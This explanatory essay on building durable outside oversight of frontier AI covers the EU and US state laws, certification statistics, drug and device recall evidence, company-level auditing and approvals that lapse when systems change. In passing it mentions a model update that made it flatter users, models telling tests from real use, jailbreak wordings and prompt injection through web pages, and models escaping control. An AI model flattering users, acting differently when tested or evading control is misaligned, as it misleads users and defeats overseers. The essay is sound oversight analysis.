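# What durable oversight of AI safety would require

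## The basic terms and the laws in force

Oversight of AI safety means examining, from outside, how companies build and release their most capable AI systems, and making them change course when the examination finds problems. It is meant to prevent severe harms, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack or a system that escapes its makers' control. Until 2025, oversight in Europe and the United States depended almost entirely on promises. The leading companies wrote and published their own safety policies, and no AI statute required them to follow those policies. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature credited the companies for publishing them but found their reporting too inconsistent to protect the public. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have now put parts of this oversight into law.

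These laws will have to work on systems that their drafters never saw. Companies replace their leading models every few months, governments change every few years, and amending a statute can take even longer. People also often speak of auditing, certifying and monitoring AI as if they were interchangeable.

### Seven terms and a lift

The design of a passenger lift in an office block starts from a *standard*, a written statement of what counts as good enough or how to measure it. The main European standard for new lifts, EN 81-20, covers things like door locks and the gear that grips the guide rails when a lift car descends too fast. A standard has no legal force of its own, unlike a *regulation*, which is a rule that people must follow by law. Regulations often borrow from standards by treating a lift that meets the standard as one that meets the law.

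*Certification* is a third party's statement that a thing met a standard when the third party examined it. An inspector who certifies a new lift vouches only for its condition that day. The builder's own declaration that the lift is sound is weaker because no outsider has confirmed it. The EU's AI Act relies on the manufacturer's own declaration for most products, as George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center notes, whereas a draft US federal bill would require assessment by an independent third party. The EU Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models.

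An *audit* is an independent examination of claims, systems or practices against a standard. The *auditor*, who may be a public official or a private firm, could read the maintenance company's logbooks, ask whether its engineers had the right training and check in the shaft that the recorded repairs were made. An audit can end in a list of faults, whereas certification ends in a yes or a no, and it often examines the organisation more than the machine.

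*Monitoring* means collecting information about a thing in use. For example, sensors count a lift's door faults and send the totals to a server. This is monitoring even if nobody reads the totals, but it is not an audit, because nobody has compared them with anything. *Enforcement* means using legal power to make someone comply or to penalise them for failing to, as when an inspector forbids the owner to run the lift until the brake works.

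*Continuing oversight* is repeated or constant examination by an outside body that can act on what it finds. Britain requires it for lifts. Under the Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998, a competent person must examine a lift that carries people, normally every six months. An examiner who finds a defect that could soon cause serious injury cannot shut down the lift but must send the report to the enforcing authority, which can prohibit the lift's use. This link between the examiner and an authority that can act distinguishes the arrangement from a series of audits.

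### Overseeing a company and watching a machine

Lawmakers also use the phrase "human oversight", but in a different sense. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can watch them run, step in and stop them. This kind of oversight resembles the work of an office guard who sees a lift stuck between floors and presses a button, rather than that of a lift inspector who visits occasionally.

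Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, found that management research and AI policy both mix the two senses, and proposed separating them. They use *control* for operational measures, taken before or during a system's use, that aim to prevent failure. *Oversight* happens after the event, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid future ones. Under these definitions, the guard with the button exercises control, even if a statute calls it oversight.

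The line between oversight and control depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A quality inspector at the end of a production line is an overseer if the boundary is around the machinery, and part of the control system if it is around the whole factory. It matters more to a regulator that oversight meant to prevent harm cannot do so alone. Testers who attack a model before release may find a flaw, but only a control, such as further training or a filter on the model's answers, removes it. A regulator who examines a company is therefore mostly checking whether its controls work. The presence of a person is poor evidence that they do, because an employee whose job is to approve a decision that software has already made provides what Manheim and Homewood call "a veneer of human oversight".

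### A product that keeps changing

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions and operating a web browser. A *developer* is a company that trains frontier models. A model is a very large set of numbers, which the developer adjusts by training the model on text, images and code until it gives useful output.

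Developers release new models several times a year. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February, o3 in April, GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Developers also retrain models between releases without changing their names. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because it had caused the model to flatter its users. A developer can also leave the model itself unchanged but connect it to new tools, such as a browser, a customer's files or a program that runs code. A model that could only describe an attack on a computer network may then be able to attempt one.

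A *material change* is a change to a system or its use large enough that earlier safety evidence may no longer hold. Replacing a lift's motor is a material change, but repainting the lift is not. Material changes are harder to identify in AI, and the state laws leave much of that judgment to developers. Each developer describes in its own policy how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report.

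### Four jobs

Any regime for such a product must assign four jobs: writing the rules, gathering evidence about what developers and their models do, judging that evidence against the rules, and acting on the judgement. Standards and regulations are the rules. Evidence comes from monitoring and from *incident reports*, which notify an authority that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Auditors and certifiers both gather evidence and judge it. Enforcement means acting on the judgement. For British lifts, engineers and ministers write the rules, a competent person gathers and judges the evidence, and a public authority acts on the judgement.

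A regime can fail because nobody holds one of the jobs, usually the job of reading the reports. It can also fail because one body holds too many of them. If the developer writes the detailed rule, gathers the evidence and judges it, the public has little more than the developer's word. If a single agency holds all four jobs, they are all vulnerable at once to *capture*, in which a regulator or standards body comes to favour the interests of those it oversees.

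### The laws as they stand in December 2026

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the three state laws share a template, and their definitions match almost word for word. A model counts as "frontier" if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those the developer used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Giving a model new tools adds little to the total because it requires little or no training. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in gross revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers must still publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents.

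All three also cover the same risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from control. Each large developer must publish and follow a *safety framework*, a document describing how the developer identifies and limits severe risks.

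The EU AI Act covers smaller models than the state laws do, and it has no revenue test. All developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market have duties under it, and heavier safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would come under the European safety duties but fall outside the frontier laws of all three states. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and other developers have to show compliance another way.

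| Law | Whom it covers | Since when | Who writes the rule | Who gathers evidence | Who judges it | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market; heavier duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Duties: 2 August 2025. Commission's enforcement powers: 2 August 2026 | EU legislators; experts (the Code); developers (their frameworks) | Developers; the Commission on request | Developers, then the Commission's AI Office | The Commission |
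| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500m revenue | 1 January 2026 | Legislature (the headings); developers (the content) | Developers; staff and the public can report | Developers; Office of Emergency Services reviews incidents | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | From 1 January 2027 | Legislature; a new office in the Department of Financial Services; developers | Developers; the public can report | Developers; the new office reviews incidents | Attorney General; the new office over filings and fees |
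| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Registration from 1 January 2027; frameworks and yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | Legislature; developers | Developers; outside auditors from 2028 | Auditors (compliance); the emergency agency and Attorney General review incidents | Attorney General; the emergency agency over filings and fees |

Two of the four laws bind developers today. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the act's main provisions and moved its start to 1 January 2027.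 The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The text of that law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, delays both the framework and audit requirements until 2028.

The laws in force provide least for judging models and safety frameworks. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, California's emergency office runs a confidential portal for reports of critical safety incidents and for periodic summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. The office must review the incident reports, but no provision requires it to test models or assess the quality of frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report whose lead writer was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes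 SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify it. So far the statute provides more for disclosure than for verification, and the report acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its means of evaluating models.

California, New York and parts of the EU Act rely on disclosure, but Illinois will go further and require independent verification, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The auditor will check whether the developer did what the act and its own framework require, so a developer with a modest framework could still pass.

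The European Commission has the widest powers on paper and has begun to use the mildest of them. In November 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, asking how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports these questions and an open letter in which three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged full enforcement and complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. For now, evidence under both laws in force comes mainly from the companies.

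Still, the pattern is spreading. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well.

### What "durable" means

A *durable regime* is a set of rules and institutions that keeps working, and can be corrected, as technology, governments and markets change. It keeps working if someone still does each of the four jobs, with real effect on developers. A regime fails this test if its statute remains law but the agency responsible for it has lost its staff. If the statute is replaced, the regime can still pass, provided the new law covers the same four jobs. The Illinois act allows for this by letting a developer comply through a federal law instead, as long as that law also requires independent audits at least roughly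 as strict as the act's own.

A correctable regime needs people with the authority to find out that a rule is wrong and to change it before the error does much harm, without dismantling the other rules. Changes include dropping duties that turn out to be useless as well as adding missing ones.

These two requirements can conflict, because a rule that is hard for a hostile government to weaken is also hard for a well-meaning one to correct. California's figure of 10²⁶ operations is written into the statute, so no governor can quietly raise it, and no agency can lower it if developers learn to reach dangerous capabilities with less computing. The state's remedy is a yearly recommendation from the California Department of Technology on whether to update the definitions. The first is due on 1 January 2027, and the official entry for the department's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and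 Professions Code* shows no end date. But the legislature has to act before any definition changes. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends on this upkeep.

Other lawmakers chose more flexibility. The EU Act lets the Commission amend the Act's threshold without a new statute, unless Parliament or the member states object. New York's new office may write rules and consider further reporting duties without going back to the legislature. These powers are optional, however, so a later head of the office who disliked the law could leave them unused.

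Ziosi and colleagues warn that governments that respond too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because detailed rules cannot keep pace with the technology. Developers can revise a framework far faster than a legislature can revise a statute, but they can also weaken it. In all three states, a large developer that materially weakens its framework need only publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

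California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September 2026 Senate negotiators had a draft bill that would override state AI laws, put a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Such a bill could end SB 53 and still strengthen the fourth job, acting on the evidence. Whether the oversight regime survived the loss of the statute would depend on who then gathered the evidence and who judged it.

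## What a one-time certificate can prove

Some governments require a one-time approval before anyone may sell certain products, such as new medicines. None of the four AI laws requires a developer to get outside approval before releasing a model, although the Senate's draft bill would let the federal government stop a release.

The argument against relying on a one-time certificate has three premises. Tests are a small sample of what a product will do once it is on sale. The results cover only what the examiners tested, which may be one part of something larger. And people use the product after release in ways the examiners did not try. If all three are true, a certificate can be accurate and still give the public little information about how the product will behave over the following year.

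### The arithmetic of a clean record

Take a tester who runs a model 10,000 times, on tasks picked at random from the work people will give it, and never sees it fail. Call the unknown chance of failure on any one run *p*. If the runs do not affect one another, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* would make a long clean record very unlikely, so the record is evidence against high values. By convention, the tester rules out every *p* that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound, solves this equation:

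(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the equation reduces to:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but these tests cannot show it. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the tester would need 300 million clean runs, as many as the public makes in three days.

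Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same calculation for self-driving cars. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had 55 cars at the time and had covered about 1.3 million miles in self-driving mode since 2009.

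That is the easiest version of the problem because it assumes that nobody dies. Real cars will have some fatal crashes, and a regulator may want to know how often. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe around 96 deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet roughly 500 years. A larger fleet could drive those miles in less time.

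More common failures are much easier to measure. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles, or two months of driving, would be enough to show that self-driving cars injure people no more often. Testing before release can therefore show that a product does not fail often. The AI laws are mostly about rare failures, though, and testing cannot show that a very rare failure is as rare as the public would want.

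Good testers can do better than the formula suggests because they target the tasks where they expect the model to be weak, and 10,000 clean results on hard cases are stronger evidence than 10,000 on ordinary ones. Engineers can certify a bridge without sending a billion lorries over it because they know how steel behaves and can calculate the load. Developers have no comparably strong theory for frontier models, but evidence about how a model's safeguards work can still provide information that a count of trials cannot.

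Attackers choose their requests deliberately. Someone who finds a wording that gets past a model's safeguards can reuse it and share it. A failure that would occur once in a million ordinary requests can then happen whenever someone wants it to.

### What happened to approved drugs and devices

There is good reason to expect frontier models to behave differently in use than in testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that a model's capabilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the other software it works with, and that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use. No government has certified enough frontier models for anyone to measure how well such certificates hold up, but certification in medicine has a long record.

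Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent warning on a drug's label) and public safety communications. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one of these events. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

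The size of drug trials explains part of this. Most trials used for FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to coverage of the study in The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. If none of 1,000 patients suffers a given side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 333 by the 3/*n* rule, or 3,000 cases among a million patients. A harm that takes two years to appear would not show up in a six-month trial of any size.

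These figures don't justify abolishing drug approval. Of the 123 events that Downing and colleagues counted, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications and only three were withdrawals. The FDA seldom approved a drug that later had to come off the market for safety reasons, but it approved about a third of the drugs without a full account of their dangers. The study also covers only approved drugs, so it cannot measure how much harm the FDA prevented by rejecting others.

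The amount of evidence available at approval seems to matter. Drugs with accelerated approval, which lets the FDA act on early signs of benefit, had safety events at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs. Speed alone does not explain the difference, because drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. In a later group of 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 36 (69%) had some safety action afterwards, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. That figure is not comparable with the 32% because it includes ordinary new label warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out.

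Medical devices that contain AI are a closer comparison, and most of them face a less demanding test. Nearly all reach the US market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that the older device may itself have had little clinical testing, so gaps in the evidence can carry over from one approval to the next. A 510(k) clearance is therefore evidence that a device resembles an earlier one, not that it helps patients.

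*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty of them (6.3%) had 182 recalls in total, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. The study left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so it may have missed some repairs.

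*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers an overlapping set of 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled, at a median of 458 days after approval. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. The gap narrowed once other differences between devices were taken into account. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped widely.

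Their most useful finding for the third premise is that usage problems were the most common type among the recalled devices, coming up for 12 of the 43. These problems include people failing to use the software as its manufacturer expected. Even a thorough test of the software alone could easily miss such a problem.

### Model, system or company

Lee and colleagues also found that devices from companies listed on a stock exchange had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, a stronger association than they found for missing validation. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early, but they did not test this. If they are right, an examiner who looks only at the device would miss one cause of its failures.

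An AI examiner faces the same choice of what to examine. One option is the model, meaning the trained numbers. Another is the deployed system, which is the model plus the developer's standing instructions, the filters on input and output, and the tools the model can use. The widest option is the company, including its unreleased models, computers, security and how its managers decide what to release.

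A certificate for the model alone can understate or overstate the risk. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one conversation may still help if a user splits the task over several conversations, or if other software chains its answers together. Conversely, a model with dangerous abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls. A certificate for the deployed system avoids both mistakes, but it depends on the settings on the day of the test, and a developer can switch on a new tool or relax a filter in an afternoon.

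Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that even a sound verdict on a deployed system can mislead people about its maker. They call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part as enough to judge the whole. An auditor may correctly find a developer's public product well controlled while the company also runs a riskier system, such as a research model, a version for a particular customer or an internal tool with wider permissions than the public gets. Judgments about security can go wrong in the same way. If the product's login and abuse checks are excellent but the model's weights sit on a poorly guarded server, a thief can copy the weights and run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved.

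Brundage and colleagues conclude that the company should be the main unit of audit, with tests of individual models and systems as evidence about it. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that already assess frontier models and might gain from wider auditing. The examples are sound regardless of who offers them, though, because each describes how a finding about one part can be true while another part poses a serious danger.

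Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reach a similar conclusion from a legal perspective. (Both also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two papers are not wholly independent.) They first argue that some dangers are not properties of any model. Even a perfect test of every model would not detect a foreign government stealing a developer's training method to build its own model, an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems, or managers quietly abolishing the committee that was supposed to prevent such things.

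Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare drugs with banks. Once a drug has left the factory, little that its maker does will make that batch more dangerous, so it makes sense to approve the drug itself. A bank sells its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so governments supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier developers are more like banks. The drug records suggest that the contrast is even stronger than they make it, because a drug's approval goes out of date as doctors learn more about the drug, even though the drug stays the same. With a frontier model, both the knowledge and the product change.

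A law has to define which developers it covers and what its examiners look at. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base both on the company, and give the example of a law covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development. They distrust thresholds based on training compute. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a California bill vetoed that month. The three state laws now combine the two approaches, using compute and revenue thresholds to decide who is covered and imposing duties that extend to how the company is run. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step.

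One objection is that a developer could split itself into several companies, each below the limit. They reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers the trick would be obvious. A law aimed at the biggest spenders would not cover a cheap model from a minor developer, even if that model could help someone build a biological weapon. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate such models.

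Certifying a company also has a weakness that neither paper emphasizes, which is that a certificate becomes vaguer as it covers more. A finding that a developer is well run does not establish whether its newest model will give useful advice about a pathogen, so somebody still has to test the model. It is also hard to examine a whole company well. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, and they consider the two highest grades not yet feasible.

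### The case for a gate

Most other checks begin after the public has been exposed to a product. An authority can read incident reports only after incidents or near misses have occurred. That is tolerable when failures are frequent and small, as with a device that misreads some scans, because the manufacturer can learn from the early ones. It is much harder to accept when a failure could cause the mass casualties that the state laws are meant to prevent. Some products also can't be recalled. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot get them back.

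Requiring approval before release also gives the authority leverage. The developer loses money each week it waits, so it has a reason to produce evidence and fix what the examiner objects to. After release, the authority has to show that the model is dangerous, and thousands of businesses that depend on the model will ask to keep it. Applying the requirement to every developer also protects the cautious ones, which would otherwise lose customers to faster rivals whenever they held a model back for more tests.

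The medical evidence gives this case some support. Devices backed by a clinical study had fewer recalls, and very few of the drugs that passed the FDA's much stricter test had to be withdrawn. A weak certificate can be a reason to demand better evidence before approval, as well as a reason to keep monitoring afterwards.

Stricter approval requirements also have drawbacks. Kalra and Paddock describe how a decision can go wrong by approving a car that is more dangerous than a human driver, or by rejecting a safer one and leaving people exposed to the crashes that humans cause. An authority that demanded statistical proof that a model would almost never cause a catastrophe would have to reject every model, so it must accept weaker evidence, which makes its approval prove less. A check at release also comes too late for a model that the developer is already using internally to write software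 or run experiments.

How much a gate matters therefore depends on the kind of harm one expects. If most of it will build up gradually through many small failures, an authority will learn more from a month of real use than from any test, and delaying the release mainly delays that learning. But if the worst harm could be sudden and irreversible, even a gate that catches only the obvious dangers is worth having. Kalra and Paddock, who studied gradual harm, concluded that regulation of a fast-changing technology cannot take "a one-shot approach". They wanted pilot studies, scheduled reviews and requirements that change with the results, all of which are compatible with a gate at the start.

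Advocates of a full approval regime for AI want one law to include four things: a safety standard set by someone other than the developer, an independent audit against that standard before release, the power to block a model that fails, and incident reporting after release. The developer would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough. Some would start with only the ten or twelve largest developers, so that start-ups are exempt and a small agency could run the regime.

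Congress has been considering parts of this design separately. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In September, OpenAI backed parts of the bill, including the audits. This was the company's first support for a federal rule requiring outsiders to assess developers' work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. An audit requirement works as a gate only if the developer must wait for the result and someone can act on a bad one.

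The draft Senate bill would give the government the power to act. Its negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan reported that they had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. They also disagreed over who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court, where a judge might have to decide how much a set of tests can prove.

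## Approvals that lapse when the system changes

A *conditional approval* lists the facts it depends on, and it lapses or drops to a lower grade when one of them changes. For a frontier model, those facts might include its version, the tools it can use, its filter settings and the kinds of customer who have access. An ordinary certificate depends on similar facts but stays in force after they stop being true.

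Anyone designing such an approval has to settle who decides whether a change is material, who must report it, and whether people can keep using the product in the meantime. Aviation law, American medical device law and the EU AI Act each do this differently, and Brundage and colleagues propose another arrangement for frontier AI.

### Configuration drift

*Configuration drift* happens when a system gradually departs from the set-up that examiners approved. It can make a model riskier even if the numbers learned in training stay the same. For example, a developer might connect the model to a web browser, exposing it to malicious instructions planted in web pages. An engineer might loosen a filter because it was blocking harmless questions from chemists. A product team might rewrite the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Further training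 changes the model itself. Each change may be sensible on its own and still remove something that the approval relied on.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, sorts such changes into four layers: the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the organisation. Organisational changes are easy to overlook because they can leave the software untouched, as when a company halves the number of people who check a model's decisions.

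A system's use can also drift. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach describes a tool that a company adopts to summarise documents and later uses to rank them, and another that was meant to advise staff but in practice makes the decision because they defer to it. In both cases the paperwork stays in order. These illustrations don't show how common the problem is. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the EU AI Act tacitly assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. They think this assumption fails for *agents*, which carry out long tasks with outside tools and little supervision.

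### Aircraft certificates and directives

A *type certificate* is an aviation authority's approval of an aircraft design, including its operating limits. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major and needs approval before airlines can use it. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the manufacturer must apply for a new certificate. The manufacturer brings each change to the FAA, which has the final say on how to classify it. The FAA delegates many of the checks to manufacturers' own staff. While a change is under review, airlines keep flying the design that the FAA has already approved.

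An *airworthiness directive* applies when the design has not changed but the authority has learned something new about it. Manufacturers must report certain failures and defects. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it can order inspections, repairs or new operating limits, and nobody may fly an affected aircraft in breach of the order. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 similar aircraft until engineers had inspected them, but the type certificate remained valid.

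A directive is unlikely to fix a problem that the regulator has misdiagnosed. After a 737 MAX 8 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that changed the flight manual but left the aircraft in service. Another crashed in Ethiopia the following March, and the FAA then grounded the type for 20 months.

An AI authority with the same power could order a developer to disconnect a tool or restore an old filter. A developer that runs the model on its own computers could comply within hours, much faster than an airline can inspect a fleet. The order would have little effect on a model whose weights are already public.

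### The FDA's change plans

A manufacturer usually needs the FDA's permission before making a significant change to a medical device. This requirement suits pacemakers better than software that is retrained every few months. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the manufacturer ask for permission for planned changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out three parts of the plan: a description of the changes; the method for developing, testing and installing them; and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

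The method must include pass marks that the manufacturer sets beforehand. Say a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans and wants to retrain it on images from more hospitals. Its plan would state which test images it will use and how many tumours the new version must find. If the FDA authorises the plan and the retrained version passes, the company can release it without asking again. If it fails, releasing it would deviate from the plan. A device that deviates is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized or seek a court order against the company.

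The FDA decides in advance which changes are acceptable, and the manufacturer decides whether a particular update fits. The manufacturer must document the update, and the FDA recommends telling users about changes that affect how they use the device. A significant change that the FDA hasn't accepted in advance will probably need a new submission, and the manufacturer has to wait for the FDA's decision before installing the change.

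How much control a predetermined change control plan provides depends on how narrow it is. In its 2024 draft guidance for medical devices generally, the FDA wanted plans to include only "a few, specific modifications" that a manufacturer can test, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* by the law firm King & Spalding. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, explains in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* that major changes to a device's intended use generally do not belong in a plan. A practitioner quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, advised manufacturers to think five or more years ahead. Few frontier AI developers could describe their products five years from now in enough detail to set pass marks for them.

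### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes to *high-risk* systems, such as software for screening job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. A *substantial modification* is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan for in that assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system counts as a new system and needs its own assessment, while the earlier version keeps the original one.

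The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the rule as enacted in 2024. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider does the assessment itself, so reopening the approval means checking its own work again. The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. Gardhouse and colleagues give the postponed dates as December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system.

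Whoever changes a system is the first to judge whether the change is substantial. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, but CERRE finds no apparent duty on the customer to tell the original provider about the modification. National authorities can intervene afterwards.

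The Act's test compares a changed system with an assessed one, but general-purpose assistants usually haven't been assessed. A customer that deliberately turns one into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must assess it. The rule is harder to apply when HR staff start asking the company's general assistant to compare candidates, or when an agent ranks some applicants as one step in a larger task, perhaps without anyone having decided to change its purpose.

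### Live certification

Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to audit findings about frontier developers through *live certification*. Each certificate would specify the model version, the safety configuration, how people get access, and the criteria for a material change. Companies would warn auditors about coming changes, and automated monitoring would raise an alert when a system departs from its certified settings. After a material change, the certificate would be marked as doubtful or downgraded until someone has reviewed it.

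This moves the decision at least partly away from the developer, because the auditor judges the change against criteria in the certificate. The monitoring can also catch changes that the developer failed to report. But a downgrade does not by itself take a model off the market. A law, an insurer or a large customer has to attach a consequence to it, such as a ban on new sales until the review is over. Even without one, a downgrade would inform the public, which the FDA's private correspondence with a manufacturer may not do.

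Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how much a model's abilities must change before it needs a new certificate. Financial auditors, by contrast, have long-established ways of deciding how large an error must be to matter to investors.

### Revising the safety case

A safety case can help identify which changes should cause an approval to lapse, because it sets out why each safeguard matters. For example, a developer might argue that its model will not help a novice make a pathogen. The argument might rest on tests comparing novices who use the model with novices who use a search engine, a filter that blocks dangerous questions, and identity checks for customers who want the filter removed. If the tests alone are convincing, relaxing the filter changes little. If they show that the model is dangerously helpful, the argument depends on the filter, and relaxing it is a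 material change.

Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must review the whole case at least every five years. A revision that materially changes the case takes effect only after the regulator accepts it.

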